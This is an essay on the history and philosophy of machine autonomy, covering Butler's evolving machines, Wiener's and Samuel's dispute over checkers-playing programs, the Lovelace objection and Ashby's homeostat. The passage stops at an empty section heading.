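# Can Machines Develop Themselves? Machine Autonomy and the Human Designer, from Cybernetics to AI

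## The question and its background

The dispute over machine autonomy is about whether machines can develop and improve without human technicians, or whether technical development always needs a human inventor. The English writer Samuel Butler posed a well-known early version of the question in 1863. Mathematicians, engineers and brain scientists took it up in the 1940s in cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines use feedback for control and communication. Philosophers and other engineers responded to them, and the argument has returned now that AI systems help build AI systems.

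The two sides often talk past each other, because "a machine that develops itself" can mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of self-acting machine

A self-regulating machine measures a result of its own operation and acts to keep that result near a set value. A household thermostat, the usual example, switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. The rule that connects temperature to switch stays the same however long the device runs.

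In a learning machine the rule itself changes. Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, defined learning in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle. It learns if its performance is judged by a criterion of merit and its operation adjusts the principle so that performance tends to improve by that criterion. His example was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that played checkers (draughts) and got better with experience. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had already described how such programs work. In the simplest case the program gives each legal move a score, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where the f's are factors such as pieces gained or mobility and the w's are their weights, and it plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing and works out which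 weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost. This changes the weights but not the list of factors or the aim of winning, which the programmer set.

A self-reproducing machine makes another machine of its own kind, which can do the same in turn. Learning is a separate ability. A program that has learned to beat its author at checkers cannot build another computer like the one it runs on. Programmers also write short programs, called quines, whose only output is their own text, and running a quine repeatedly does not improve it.

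A self-improving machine designs a successor better than itself. Copying alone is not enough, since a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original and a faulty one is usually worse. Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the race, which works through the reproduction of individuals. But selection also requires variation among the copies and some way of eliminating the worse ones, and copying alone does not eliminate any. For improvement to continue past one generation, the successor must also be a competent designer. If a checkers program wrote a stronger checkers program that could not itself write programs, the improvement would stop after one generation.

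These do not form a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A machine might design an excellent successor but be unable to make any of its parts, so people would have to build it.

### The designer's six tasks

"Needs a human inventor" is just as loose. It bundles together jobs that different people usually do, often in different decades. Before a thermostat can hang on a wall and go on working there, somebody has to do all of the following:

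- Set the goal. Someone decides that the room should stay at 20 degrees, and before that, that temperature is the thing to control rather than humidity or the fuel bill.
- Supply candidate designs. One engineer proposes a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, another an electronic sensor with a chip.
- Judge the candidates. A tester measures how far the room drifts under each design, how often the boiler switches on and off and how soon the contacts wear out, and the firm keeps one design and drops the other.
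- Build it. A factory makes the parts and puts them together, out of metal that somebody else mined and refined.
- Maintain it. The householder changes the battery, and a technician recalibrates the sensor when it starts to read two degrees high.
- Coordinate it with other machines. The thermostat must suit the boiler's wiring, and in a house that also has air conditioning someone must see that the heating does not aim at 22 degrees while the cooling aims at 19.

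An ordinary thermostat performs none of the six tasks. It replaces the person who used to tend the stove, who was an operator, not a designer. A thermostat that learned when to start heating on a cold morning would do a little of the supplying and judging, within limits its makers had set. A self-reproducing thermostat would do the building. One that designed its own successor would do much more of the supplying and judging, but might still get its goal from the householder. Most arguments about machine autonomy concern only one or two of these tasks, so it helps to ask which ones each argument concerns.

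### Butler's evolving machines

Butler made his case in two parts. The first, *Darwin Among the Machines*, was a letter signed "Cellarius" that The Press of Christchurch published in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of nature beside the vegetable and the animal. He wrote that all machines descend from the lever, and that they had advanced from it to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, at a pace no plant or animal could match. He observed that some machines shrink as they develop, as the watch had shrunk from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that some keep useless parts from their ancestors. (His later example was the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, left over from a flat base that once kept the hot bowl off the table.) In his account, human use does for machines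 what natural selection does for animals. He argued that because people were adding daily to the machines' power and self-regulation, they were making their own successors, and would one day stand to machines as the horse and the dog stand to man. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. Monti's *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction* finds both satire and gloomy speculation in the later version, and Butler told readers of his second edition that he was illustrating the misuse of analogy. Whether or not he was serious, the argument deserves an answer.

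The argument's weak point was reproduction. The Press letter is inconsistent on this point. It says in one sentence that the birth of new machines will always remain in human hands, and a few lines later that machines may eventually acquire reproductive organs because people have an interest in giving them some.

Butler made a better case in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a traveller comes upon a country that has destroyed its machines and translates the treatise that persuaded it to. In the part called *The Machines*, the treatise's author answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He says that a reproductive system is only a system for reproducing, and that other machines already make nearly all machines. He grants that people make them do it, but points out that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system.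 The bee is part of clover's reproductive system, he argues, and people may be part of the machines' system. He also considers the objection that the machine which makes a thimble is not itself a thimble. He replies that a complicated machine is more like a city than an animal, because each part is made by its own special machines and assembly is another department of the same reproductive system.

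The clover example shows that a reproductive system can include an outsider, so needing people does not by itself stop machines from having a lineage. But the analogy is limited, because the bee only carries pollen. New varieties of clover arise in the clover's own seed, and a bee can at most favour some flowers over others. The engineers of 1872 thought up the new engines, tested them and built them. Humans also did the coordinating. *Erewhon* concedes that when one locomotive whistles and another gets out of the way, it is only because a driver has heard the whistle.

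The treatise partly answers this. It argues that machines cannot struggle against one another, so people do so for them, and anyone who fails to promote the better machine and scrap the worse falls behind his competitors. On this view, inventors are indispensable but have little control over how machines develop.

Butler had already separated two claims that are easily confused. He asserted that machines develop, meaning that their designs accumulate changes over generations in a direction that no single person chose. But he denied that the machines of his own time developed without us. He wrote in The Press that if mankind ceased to exist, the machines would fare as badly as people would without their animals, or worse. Even the machine supremacy he forecast does not require machines to develop without us, since his future masters still depend on human servants to feed them, repair them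 and help them breed.

The novel also contains a reply to this line of thought. *The Machines* closes with a rival author who sees machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot shared by five hundred passengers. If that is right, the development of machines is the latest stage in the development of human beings, and a machine developing on its own would make as little sense as a leg walking by itself. The view of machines as limbs seems to go back to a second article in The Press, which Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* as treating machines from a different point of view.

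### Cybernetics

The governor of the steam engine was one of the devices that alarmed the writer of the treatise. It consists of weighted arms on a shaft that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; as the engine slows, the weights drop and the valve opens again. Wiener (1948) honoured this device in *Cybernetics*. He named his science after the Greek word for a steersman, and documenta's *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, an art exhibition's note on the book, quotes his reason, which was to recognise James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors as the first significant paper on feedback.

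Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. If r is the desired value and y the measured value, the error is e = r − y, and the simplest smooth controller applies a correction proportional to it, u = k·e. In a room at 17 degrees that should be at 20, the error is 3, so the heating works three times as hard as it would at 19. An ordinary thermostat is cruder and only switches the heating on or off. With either controller, late readings make the system overshoot its target and swing back and forth around it. Proportional control has the same problem when k is too large.

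Measurement matters as much as the power to act. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons send back no signals about their position.

Wiener came to the subject through secret wartime work on aiming guns automatically. In 1943 he published a paper on feedback and behaviour with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008), in *The Mechanical Mind in History*, credit the paper with setting off wide interest among American scientists. The Macy Foundation then paid for a series of conferences, held from 1946 to 1953. The circle around Wiener included mathematicians and engineers such as John von Neumann and Claude Shannon and brain scientists such as Warren McCulloch, and the conferences also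 brought in social scientists. Wiener's 1948 book and the published proceedings introduced the ideas to a larger public. Britain had a parallel group, the Ratio Club, where Alan Turing and W. Ross Ashby met with young neurophysiologists and engineers, mostly between 1949 and 1953. Ashby had written about feedback in adaptive systems in 1940, three years before the American paper.

The term "artificial intelligence" came later than "cybernetics" and partly competed with it. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky used it for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Liu (2023), in *Cybernetic artificial intelligence*, repeats what he calls lore, that McCarthy chose the term to distinguish his approach from Wiener's. Programs that manipulated symbols dominated the new field in the 1960s, while cybernetics lost momentum. Work on neural networks and other adaptive systems continued, and according to Husbands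 and colleagues, such methods were central again from the late 1980s.

Cybernetics, a theory of governors and gun-aiming, made Butler's question urgent because it weakened the usual objection. Until then a sceptic could settle the matter more or less by definition, by saying that living things have purposes, learn and reproduce, while machines carry out their makers' purposes. Wiener wrote that people find it natural to assume a machine cannot make another in its own image because they draw sharp lines between living and nonliving things and between creator and creature. Cybernetics described a hand reaching for a cup and a gun following an aircraft in the same terms: a goal, a measured error and a correction. A sceptic now had to name something machines cannot do and explain why, because "it is only a machine" was no longer enough. Wiener also observed that the machines of Butler's day had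 offered only power, whereas those of 1960 did some thinking and communicating, and he therefore took Butler's prediction of machine dominance more seriously.

However, a theory that applies to both organisms and machines does not prove that machines have purposes or learn as organisms do. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, although the two are physically different. Feedback theory might explain what purpose and learning are, or it might describe only an outward pattern that organisms and machines share. Much of the philosophical criticism of cybernetics concerns which of these it does.

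### The main figures

Three cyberneticians argued that machines can develop themselves. Wiener (1894–1964) held that machines can and do exceed some of the limitations of their designers. Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a device that searches for its own way back to stability, and argued on general grounds that a machine can outdo its designer. Von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked out how an automaton could build a copy of itself, or even something more complicated.

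Their critics had little in common. Samuel (1901–1990) wrote the checkers program that Wiener liked to cite, and flatly denied that it or any other machine originates anything. The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) argued that machines pass information on but cannot be its source. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) held that a feedback device serves purposes but has none of its own. Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), another French philosopher, is the hardest to place, because he thought that technical objects evolve by their own internal logic but need people to invent them and connect them with one another.

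## Can a machine originate anything?

The view that machines originate nothing is more than a century older than Samuel's checkers program. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, stated it in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace admired the engine and thought it might one day compose music, but she wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. She held that it could follow analysis but could not anticipate any analytical truth, and that its use lay in "making available what we are already acquainted with". Halpern quotes her whole remark and defends it in *No Ghost in the Machine*.

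To originate something, in the sense that matters here, is to produce something for which the credit does not belong to whoever made or programmed the machine. Lovelace's remark then becomes a short argument:

1. A machine does only what its instructions tell it to do.
2. People supply the instructions.
3. Whatever follows from instructions that people supplied originates with those people.
4. So nothing originates with the machine.

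Lovelace did not state the third line, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A chess pupil can learn every principle she plays by from her teacher, and people will still credit her with the games she wins. Anyone who would deny a machine the same credit has to explain why its case is different.

Halpern believes Lovelace settled the question when she wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." He takes this to mean that a computer can do everything we know how to instruct it to do, and nothing else. He uses the first part to explain impressive programs. When a computer does something new, he argues, people have worked out a new algorithm, and the computer is doing what it always did. He compares people who credit the computer with thought to someone who supposes there must be an orchestra inside a CD player. The comparison fits a program that stores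 answers, but it doesn't fit a checkers program that wins games nobody had played before, because a CD only reproduces music that an orchestra has already played.

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up Lovelace's objection by name and gave several answers to it.

One of Turing's replies was that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that this was largely because his hurried calculations led him to expect the wrong results, and he expected a critic to say that the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. But he thought this criticism relied on the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

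Checkers later provided a good example of this fallacy. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta finished a long series of computations in 2007 and announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. By then the group had a database of almost 40 trillion endgame positions. The result had always followed from rules that any player could recite, but nobody had been able to prove it.

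Halpern replies that surprise is a poor guide to anything. He imagines a magician who promises to make an elephant disappear. The audience says it is surprised when the elephant vanishes, but it would be much more surprised if the elephant stayed. This seems right as far as it goes, since a kettle can surprise its owner by boiling early without being original. But the checkers proof shows that people can know the instructions without knowing the results, and that haste need not be the reason. Lovelace's engine was supposed to help with what we are already acquainted with, and nobody was acquainted with this result, except in the sense that it followed from things they knew.

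Turing also applied the objection to people. He asked who can be certain that his own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by his teachers, or from well-known general principles. If whatever follows from a person's instructions belongs to that person, a mathematician's theorem may belong to her teachers. This reply doesn't show that machines originate anything. A critic could accept that people don't either, or could say that people have something machines lack, such as a will, so what they do doesn't simply follow from what they learn.

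Turing's most constructive answer was to propose a machine that learns. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He remarked that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. He also pointed out that Lovelace had not written that a machine can do *only* what we order it to do. Halpern calls this shabby, because Turing knew what she meant and elsewhere paraphrased her with the "only" included. Halpern is probably right about the wording, but the case for learning machines does not depend on it. Samuel completed his first learning program in 1955, the year after Turing died.

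### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener rejected a belief he ascribed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion he said people often draw from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

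He allowed that, in principle, we may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build sooner or later. The danger he saw was that this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. He compared us to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory sets its automatic controls to maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, his stock of unsalable bottles has bankrupted him.

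Wiener saw evidence of originality in checkers programs that learn. He reported that they could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that the factors such a program considers may be rigid, but he held that its tactics could be "quite unforeseen" and saw originality even in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

Samuel replied in September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his argument. He held that a machine "is not a genie". It does not work by magic, it has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction it puts out nothing that people did not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe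 in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The dispute reached the general public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with an article reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat from electronic brains.

Oddly, the person who lost to the program said that nothing new came out of it. His view is easier to understand once we know what the program did.

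### How the checkers program learned

Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program could not work out every line of play. He estimated that exploring the game completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. The program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

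The score was a polynomial, the weighted sum of factors that Wiener had also described. Samuel supplied a list of 38 factors, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. He calculated one further factor, the advantage in pieces, separately, and the program could not alter it.

The difficulty was to find good weights with no expert on hand to say which moves were good. Samuel's solution relied on the fact that a score based on looking ahead is usually more reliable than one based on a glance at the board. The program learned as follows:

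1. It scored the position in front of it and saved the result.
2. At its next turn it looked ahead from the new position and worked back to a second score.
3. It subtracted the first score from the second. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the program had undervalued the earlier position, so the terms that had counted in its favour deserved more weight.
4. For each term it kept a running record, c, of how well the term's sign agreed with the sign of delta. With s = +1 for agreement and s = −1 for disagreement, the update was c ← c + (s − c)/N, where N rose in steps from 16 to 256 as the term saw more use.
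5. It set the weights from these records in powers of two. If one term had a record of 0.6 and another 0.2, the ratio was 3 and the first term got 2³, or eight, times the weight of the second.

After each move, the program put a mark against the active term with the poorest record. When a term had eight marks, the program sent it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the front.

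The program also played against itself, as two players whom Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel included this drastic step because a learner that makes only small improvements can get stuck with weights that are better than any similar weights but still not good.

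In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The program adjusted its scoring to make its quick scores agree with its later ones, and it could have achieved perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes. The fixed term for piece advantage prevented this by tying the score to something that matters in checkers. Samuel described this term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play increasingly well at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

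Samuel wrote that the program, given only the rules, a sense of direction and this list of terms, could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that even a much improved version could not outplay checker masters.

Samuel also had a large part in the improvement. In a first series of 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Samuel found, among other problems, that weak play by its opponent, Beta, often misled Alpha, and that Alpha brought in new terms too quickly. He made four important changes and ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the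 tests. Still, the learning had become much more stable because Samuel had changed the procedure by which the program adjusted its own weights.

Wiener described this difference by ranking machines in levels. Machines that follow a fixed policy are at the bottom, and those that improve their policy by learning are one level up. A machine that took over Samuel's repairs would rank higher still. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the level machines could reach, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

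### Three senses of "put in"

The phrase "put in" has at least three meanings, though Wiener and Samuel both used it as if it had one. The checkers program shows how these meanings differ.

A person can specify something by writing it down or choosing it. Samuel specified the rules of the game, the 38 terms, the value of pieces and the learning procedure, but not the weights. He wrote that their correct signs and sizes were unknown and that he had left them open.

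Samuel expected his checkers program to improve, but he can hardly have foreseen the particular moves that beat him, or he would have countered them.

Finally, a thing may be causally derived from what people supplied. The weights and the winning moves were both derived in this sense, because every step the computer took followed from the program, its weights at the time and its opponent's moves. Someone with a complete record and enough time could trace any weight back to its causes.

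Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in is false if "put in" means specified or foreseen, as a counterexample in his own paper shows. It is true if it means only that the output derives causally from what people did, at least if those people include the program's opponents as well as its programmer. Wiener did not deny this. He accepted that we could eventually understand any machine's behaviour, which we could hardly do if that behaviour had no causes.

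This also explains why Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical human will is a false one. Someone would have to believe in magic to deny that the weights were derived from anything, but not to deny that Samuel specified them, because he wrote a procedure for finding them and let it run.

The derived sense is also too weak to support Lovelace's conclusion. People's actions have causes too, including what their parents and teachers told them, but we still usually credit the person who acted. Samuel avoids this result by supposing that the human will is an exception, and that a person's choices are not mechanical products of such causes. He may be right, but this is a claim about human beings that facts about checkers programs can't establish.

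Samuel's checkers program showed real but small originality in the weights it found and the play that came from them. Beating its designer isn't enough to show this, since a crane can lift more than its designer without being original. The better reason is that finding the weights was part of the designer's job. In an earlier version, which learned only by remembering positions, Samuel chose the weights himself. He tried several sets against the recorded games of checkers masters and kept a set of four terms whose choices agreed best with theirs. The later version found and judged its own weights, so it took over part of the designer's work in both supplying candidates and judging them. It contributed nothing to the goal, and its candidates were all combinations of terms that Samuel had supplied. He would have liked the program to generate its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory way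 to make it do so.

A defender of Lovelace can say that Samuel knew how to order a machine to learn checkers, so the program did what he knew how to order it to do. But he did not know how to order it to play as well as it did. He wrote that he had been unable to define some of the concepts checkers experts use, and so could not program them. If "order" covers instructions to find out which moves are good as well as instructions to make particular moves, then Lovelace's sentence is compatible with a machine that discovers things its owner did not know.

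Samuel's argument is stronger when it comes to intentions. The program played to win because he had written it that way, and changing one sign would have made it play to lose. Wiener didn't disagree. In the same article he warned that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want. The owner of the bottle factory had chosen the goal himself, and the controls carried it out.

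The two men's real disagreement was about control. Samuel thought that a machine without a will of its own was no threat. Wiener's driver and factory owner get into trouble with machines that have no will, because each machine acts faster than the person can find out what it is doing. Samuel's reply does not answer this point, because an outcome can follow from our instructions in every detail and still arrive before we can prevent it.

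### Whether Samuel changed his mind

Samuel (1962) kept to his position two years later in *Artificial Intelligence*. He called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a serious attempt to find machine methods for problems that seem to need human intelligence.

Samuel returned to Wiener near the end of his career, when P. R. Masani, a mathematician at Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener about automatic machinery. The drafts show that he found the job awkward. In his covering letter, Samuel (1981) told Masani how difficult it was to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

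By then Samuel expected more of computers than Wiener had in 1952. Wiener had thought the machine far inferior to the brain in organisation and complexity. Samuel answered that chips with a million circuit elements were narrowing the gap, and that computers would enter many domains Wiener had thought closed to them. He remarked that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's fear of automation.

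But Samuel still thought the fear was largely unjustified and called it "almost paranoid". He quoted Wiener's 1952 statement that machines do not threaten us with an independent will and purpose, and only embody our own stupidities and shortcomings. Computers had become more complex since then, Samuel wrote, but that conclusion was still valid. In one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had raised his estimate of what machines could do, but had not changed his mind about where their purposes come from. He had also treated these as separate questions in 1960, when he denied that machines have a will while knowing that one could beat him at checkers.

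### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test that a machine could in principle pass. Suppose that a person H designs an artificial agent A. The agent passes if it meets three conditions:

- A produces some output o, such as a story or a proof.
- A did not produce o by a fluke of the hardware, and can repeat the process that led to it.
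- H, or someone who knows what H knows and has H's resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

The test is stricter than Turing's appeal to surprise. If a designer is surprised only because he calculated carelessly, he can go back and find the explanation, so the machine fails. The second condition also excludes malfunctions, the one exception Samuel allowed. Samuel's checkers program fails because he could explain any weight by pointing to the learning procedure and the record of games. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own story-writing program, BRUTUS, also fails because they knew how it put its stories together.

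The test seems to measure the designer's ignorance. Suppose two engineers build identical machines that produce the same story, but one engineer understands the design and the other copied it from a manual without understanding it. On a strict reading of the third condition, one machine passes and the other fails, although they are identical. A theory of origination that gives this result probably treats a fact about the maker as a fact about the machine.

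Giving H more knowledge and time, as the mention of H's resources suggests, would repair the test only by letting H explain any output of an ordinary computer program. Each step of such a program leaves a state that can be recorded, so with enough time H can always give an explanation, though it may be very long. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, repeats the complaint that this makes the test unbeatable, because anyone with the means to build the machine also has the means to explain it. He proposed a test that doesn't depend on what the designer can explain, in which a human judge sets the machine a creative task with constraints and decides whether the result meets them.

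With a time limit, machines could again pass the test, but the result would depend on how fast the designer works. The same machine might pass at first and fail months later because someone had finished reading its logs.

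## Ashby's argument that a machine can exceed its designer

In 1952, three years before Samuel finished his first learning program for checkers, Ashby argued that a machine could outperform its designer. He assumed only a source of random variation and a device that can detect whether some condition holds, so his argument did not depend on any particular way of learning.

### Beating and outplaying

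Ashby framed the question in terms of chess in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", a paper in a British philosophy journal. He also raised the same problem at the Macy conference in March 1952.

The idea that a machine might beat its designer was already familiar from Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), which said that a chess machine might well defeat the person who designed its program, though the designer could easily weaken its play. Ashby wanted to set aside victories that came simply from faster calculation. He proposed that if the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine should also see only three. Neither can then work the game out to the end, so both must judge the positions they reach. The machine outplays its designer only if it comes to judge positions better than he could have taught it to.

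Conant (1981) edited Ashby's papers as *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. In his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he writes that Ashby was really asking whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. According to Conant, Ashby answered that it can if the designer lets the machine use information from its own experience, in which case the true designer is the human designer together with the environment. Conant also mentions a computer program that had just defeated the world backgammon champion, but this doesn't settle Ashby's question, because a program can win by calculating further or by getting better dice.

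### Solving a problem as selecting an answer

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He thought people had built a civilisation they did not understand, and he saw no hope in waiting for a genius to sort it out, since intelligence tests found nobody with an IQ above 200. He pointed out that a workman with a thousand-horsepower machine has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

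His argument for thinking that such a thing is possible goes like this:

1. To solve a problem is to select an acceptable item from a set of possibilities.
2. A random source can supply the possibilities, including ones the designer never thought of.
3. A device can test each possibility and keep only those that meet a stated condition.
4. The designer can build this device without knowing which possibilities will pass.
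5. So the machine can reach a solution that the designer could not have specified.

Ashby defended the opening premise with examples. A child who answers a question in an intelligence test picks the right word from all the words she might have used. An animal that survives has found, among its possible actions, some that keep its food and water within safe limits. This description of problems is perhaps too general to tell us much about how anyone solves them, but it doesn't seem false, since even a mathematical proof is one string of symbols among all the strings someone could write.

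Ashby used a gas as an extreme case of a random source. A gas molecule turns left or right at each collision, and these turns can be read as binary digits. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this sequence of digits more than a hundred thousand times a second.

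They spell out cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. Ashby made the same point about a child who doodles equations. With some experience of mathematics, the child stops writing the false ones and so becomes "not more but less productive". He thought we should admire geniuses for how well they reject bad ideas, rather than for producing new ones, which is easy.

Ashby probably undervalues good suggestions. An engineer who proposes three designs, one of which works, saves the tester a lot of work compared with a source that proposes everything. Ashby could reply that the engineer has already done most of the selecting in her head. That seems fair, but then supplying candidates and judging them are separate tasks only when the supplier, like a gas, does no selecting.

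### How selection can be amplified

Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. This is Lovelace's objection restated in terms of selection. Ashby compared it to an argument that medieval engineers must often have made, that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in, so no machine can amplify his power.

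The example of a factory stoker shows what is wrong with this objection. The stoker lifts coal into a furnace, and the burning coal turns all the factory's wheels. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but the coal can release far more energy than he used to lift it, so he controls a large amount of energy with a small effort. Ashby wanted the designer to do the same with selection, using a little of it to start a process that does much more selection.

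To show that this is possible, he measured two selections in bits. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. When he chooses Green, he makes a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Both have selected Green, but from sets of very different sizes, and Ashby said that some amplification had occurred.

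The example is weaker support for Ashby's argument than it appears. He could choose between two names only because he had already narrowed 50,000 subscribers down to the two plumbers he knew, which is a selection of 14.6 bits. The final choice adds one bit, for a total of 15.6. The secretary contributes no judgement about plumbers, and she relies on whoever compiled the directory. The small selection led to a large one only by using selection that people had already done.

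Ashby's garden sieve is a better example. A gardener chooses a sieve of a certain mesh without looking at any of the stones, and the sieve then separates thousands of them from the soil because they are bigger than the holes. The extra selection comes from the stones and the mesh, much as the stoker's extra energy comes from the coal. A machine that exceeds its designer would have to get its extra selection in a similar way, by trying things and finding out which of them fail.

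### Selection by equilibrium and the homeostat

Ashby's design for such a machine connects the system X, in which we want a solution, to a device S that responds to X and can disturb it. Each part can keep the other moving, which Ashby called a power of veto, so the whole can come to rest only when both parts are at rest. The designer builds S so that it can rest only when the desired condition holds in X.

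The process then runs as follows:

1. S receives a signal that indicates whether the condition holds in X.
2. If it does not hold, S lets random disturbance through, and this changes X.
3. If it does hold, S blocks the disturbance and leaves X alone.
4. The cycle repeats until X reaches a state that lasts.

Ashby proved that if the system settles into a lasting state, that state must be a solution. As long as the condition fails, S changes at every step, whatever value the random source supplies. In a lasting state nothing changes, including S, so the condition must hold. The proof is sound, but Ashby did not prove that a solution exists or that the machine will find it in a reasonable time.

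He had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components, which acted on one another through interconnected feedbacks. Each box had a needle, and all four needles had to stay steady near the centre. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper on lifelike machine intelligence, explains that if the needles had not returned to their range after some time to settle, a stepping relay (a switch that moves from one contact to the next) selected another random set of electrical values. The machine repeated this until it found a set that brought the needles back.

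A bystander could reset the connections in any way, and the homeostat would search for a new arrangement. *Mortal Computation* notes that it could even cope with a cut wire, because the relay could substitute a different circuit. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of values from a table of random numbers, without working out in detail which would restore stability in which circumstances.

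In one sense, Ashby had supplied every solution the machine ever found, since he wired in the whole table of candidates. The machine only selected among them. He foresaw the objection that all the variation came from the designer, and proposed replacing the table with something like a noisy vacuum tube, so that nobody would have written the candidates down.

The homeostat shows that the method works, but it hardly shows a machine exceeding its designer at something difficult. A competent engineer could have calculated stable settings for four boxes. The basic machine also didn't get better at searching. If someone disturbed it the same way twice, it started its random trials again. A later extension added a memory that favoured settings that had worked before.

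### Whether noise adds information

Ashby's audience at the Macy conference was not convinced. Julian Bigelow, who co-wrote a 1943 paper with Wiener, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, argued between them that noise adds no information to a machine and that random search does no better on average than systematic search.

They were right that noise can't indicate which of two chess moves is better, because the hiss of a vacuum tube has no connection with chess. If only noise entered the machine, its play would be no better informed than before. Ruyer later built a broader argument on a similar claim, that chance creates no information.

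But the results of the trials enter the machine too. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidates works. Identifying it takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. All 10 bits come from the tests, which eliminate candidates one by one until one passes. The random source supplies none of them, because it is equally likely to produce any candidate.

Ashby described this in 1956 as a conversation between two agents. One looks at items as they turn up, and the other calls out "reject" or "accept", which gives the first a measurable amount of information. For a chess machine, its wins and losses act as the second agent. Conant meant the same thing when he counted the environment as part of the true designer. A machine that uses noise can therefore end up with information its designer never had, even though the noise itself adds none.

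### How long the search takes

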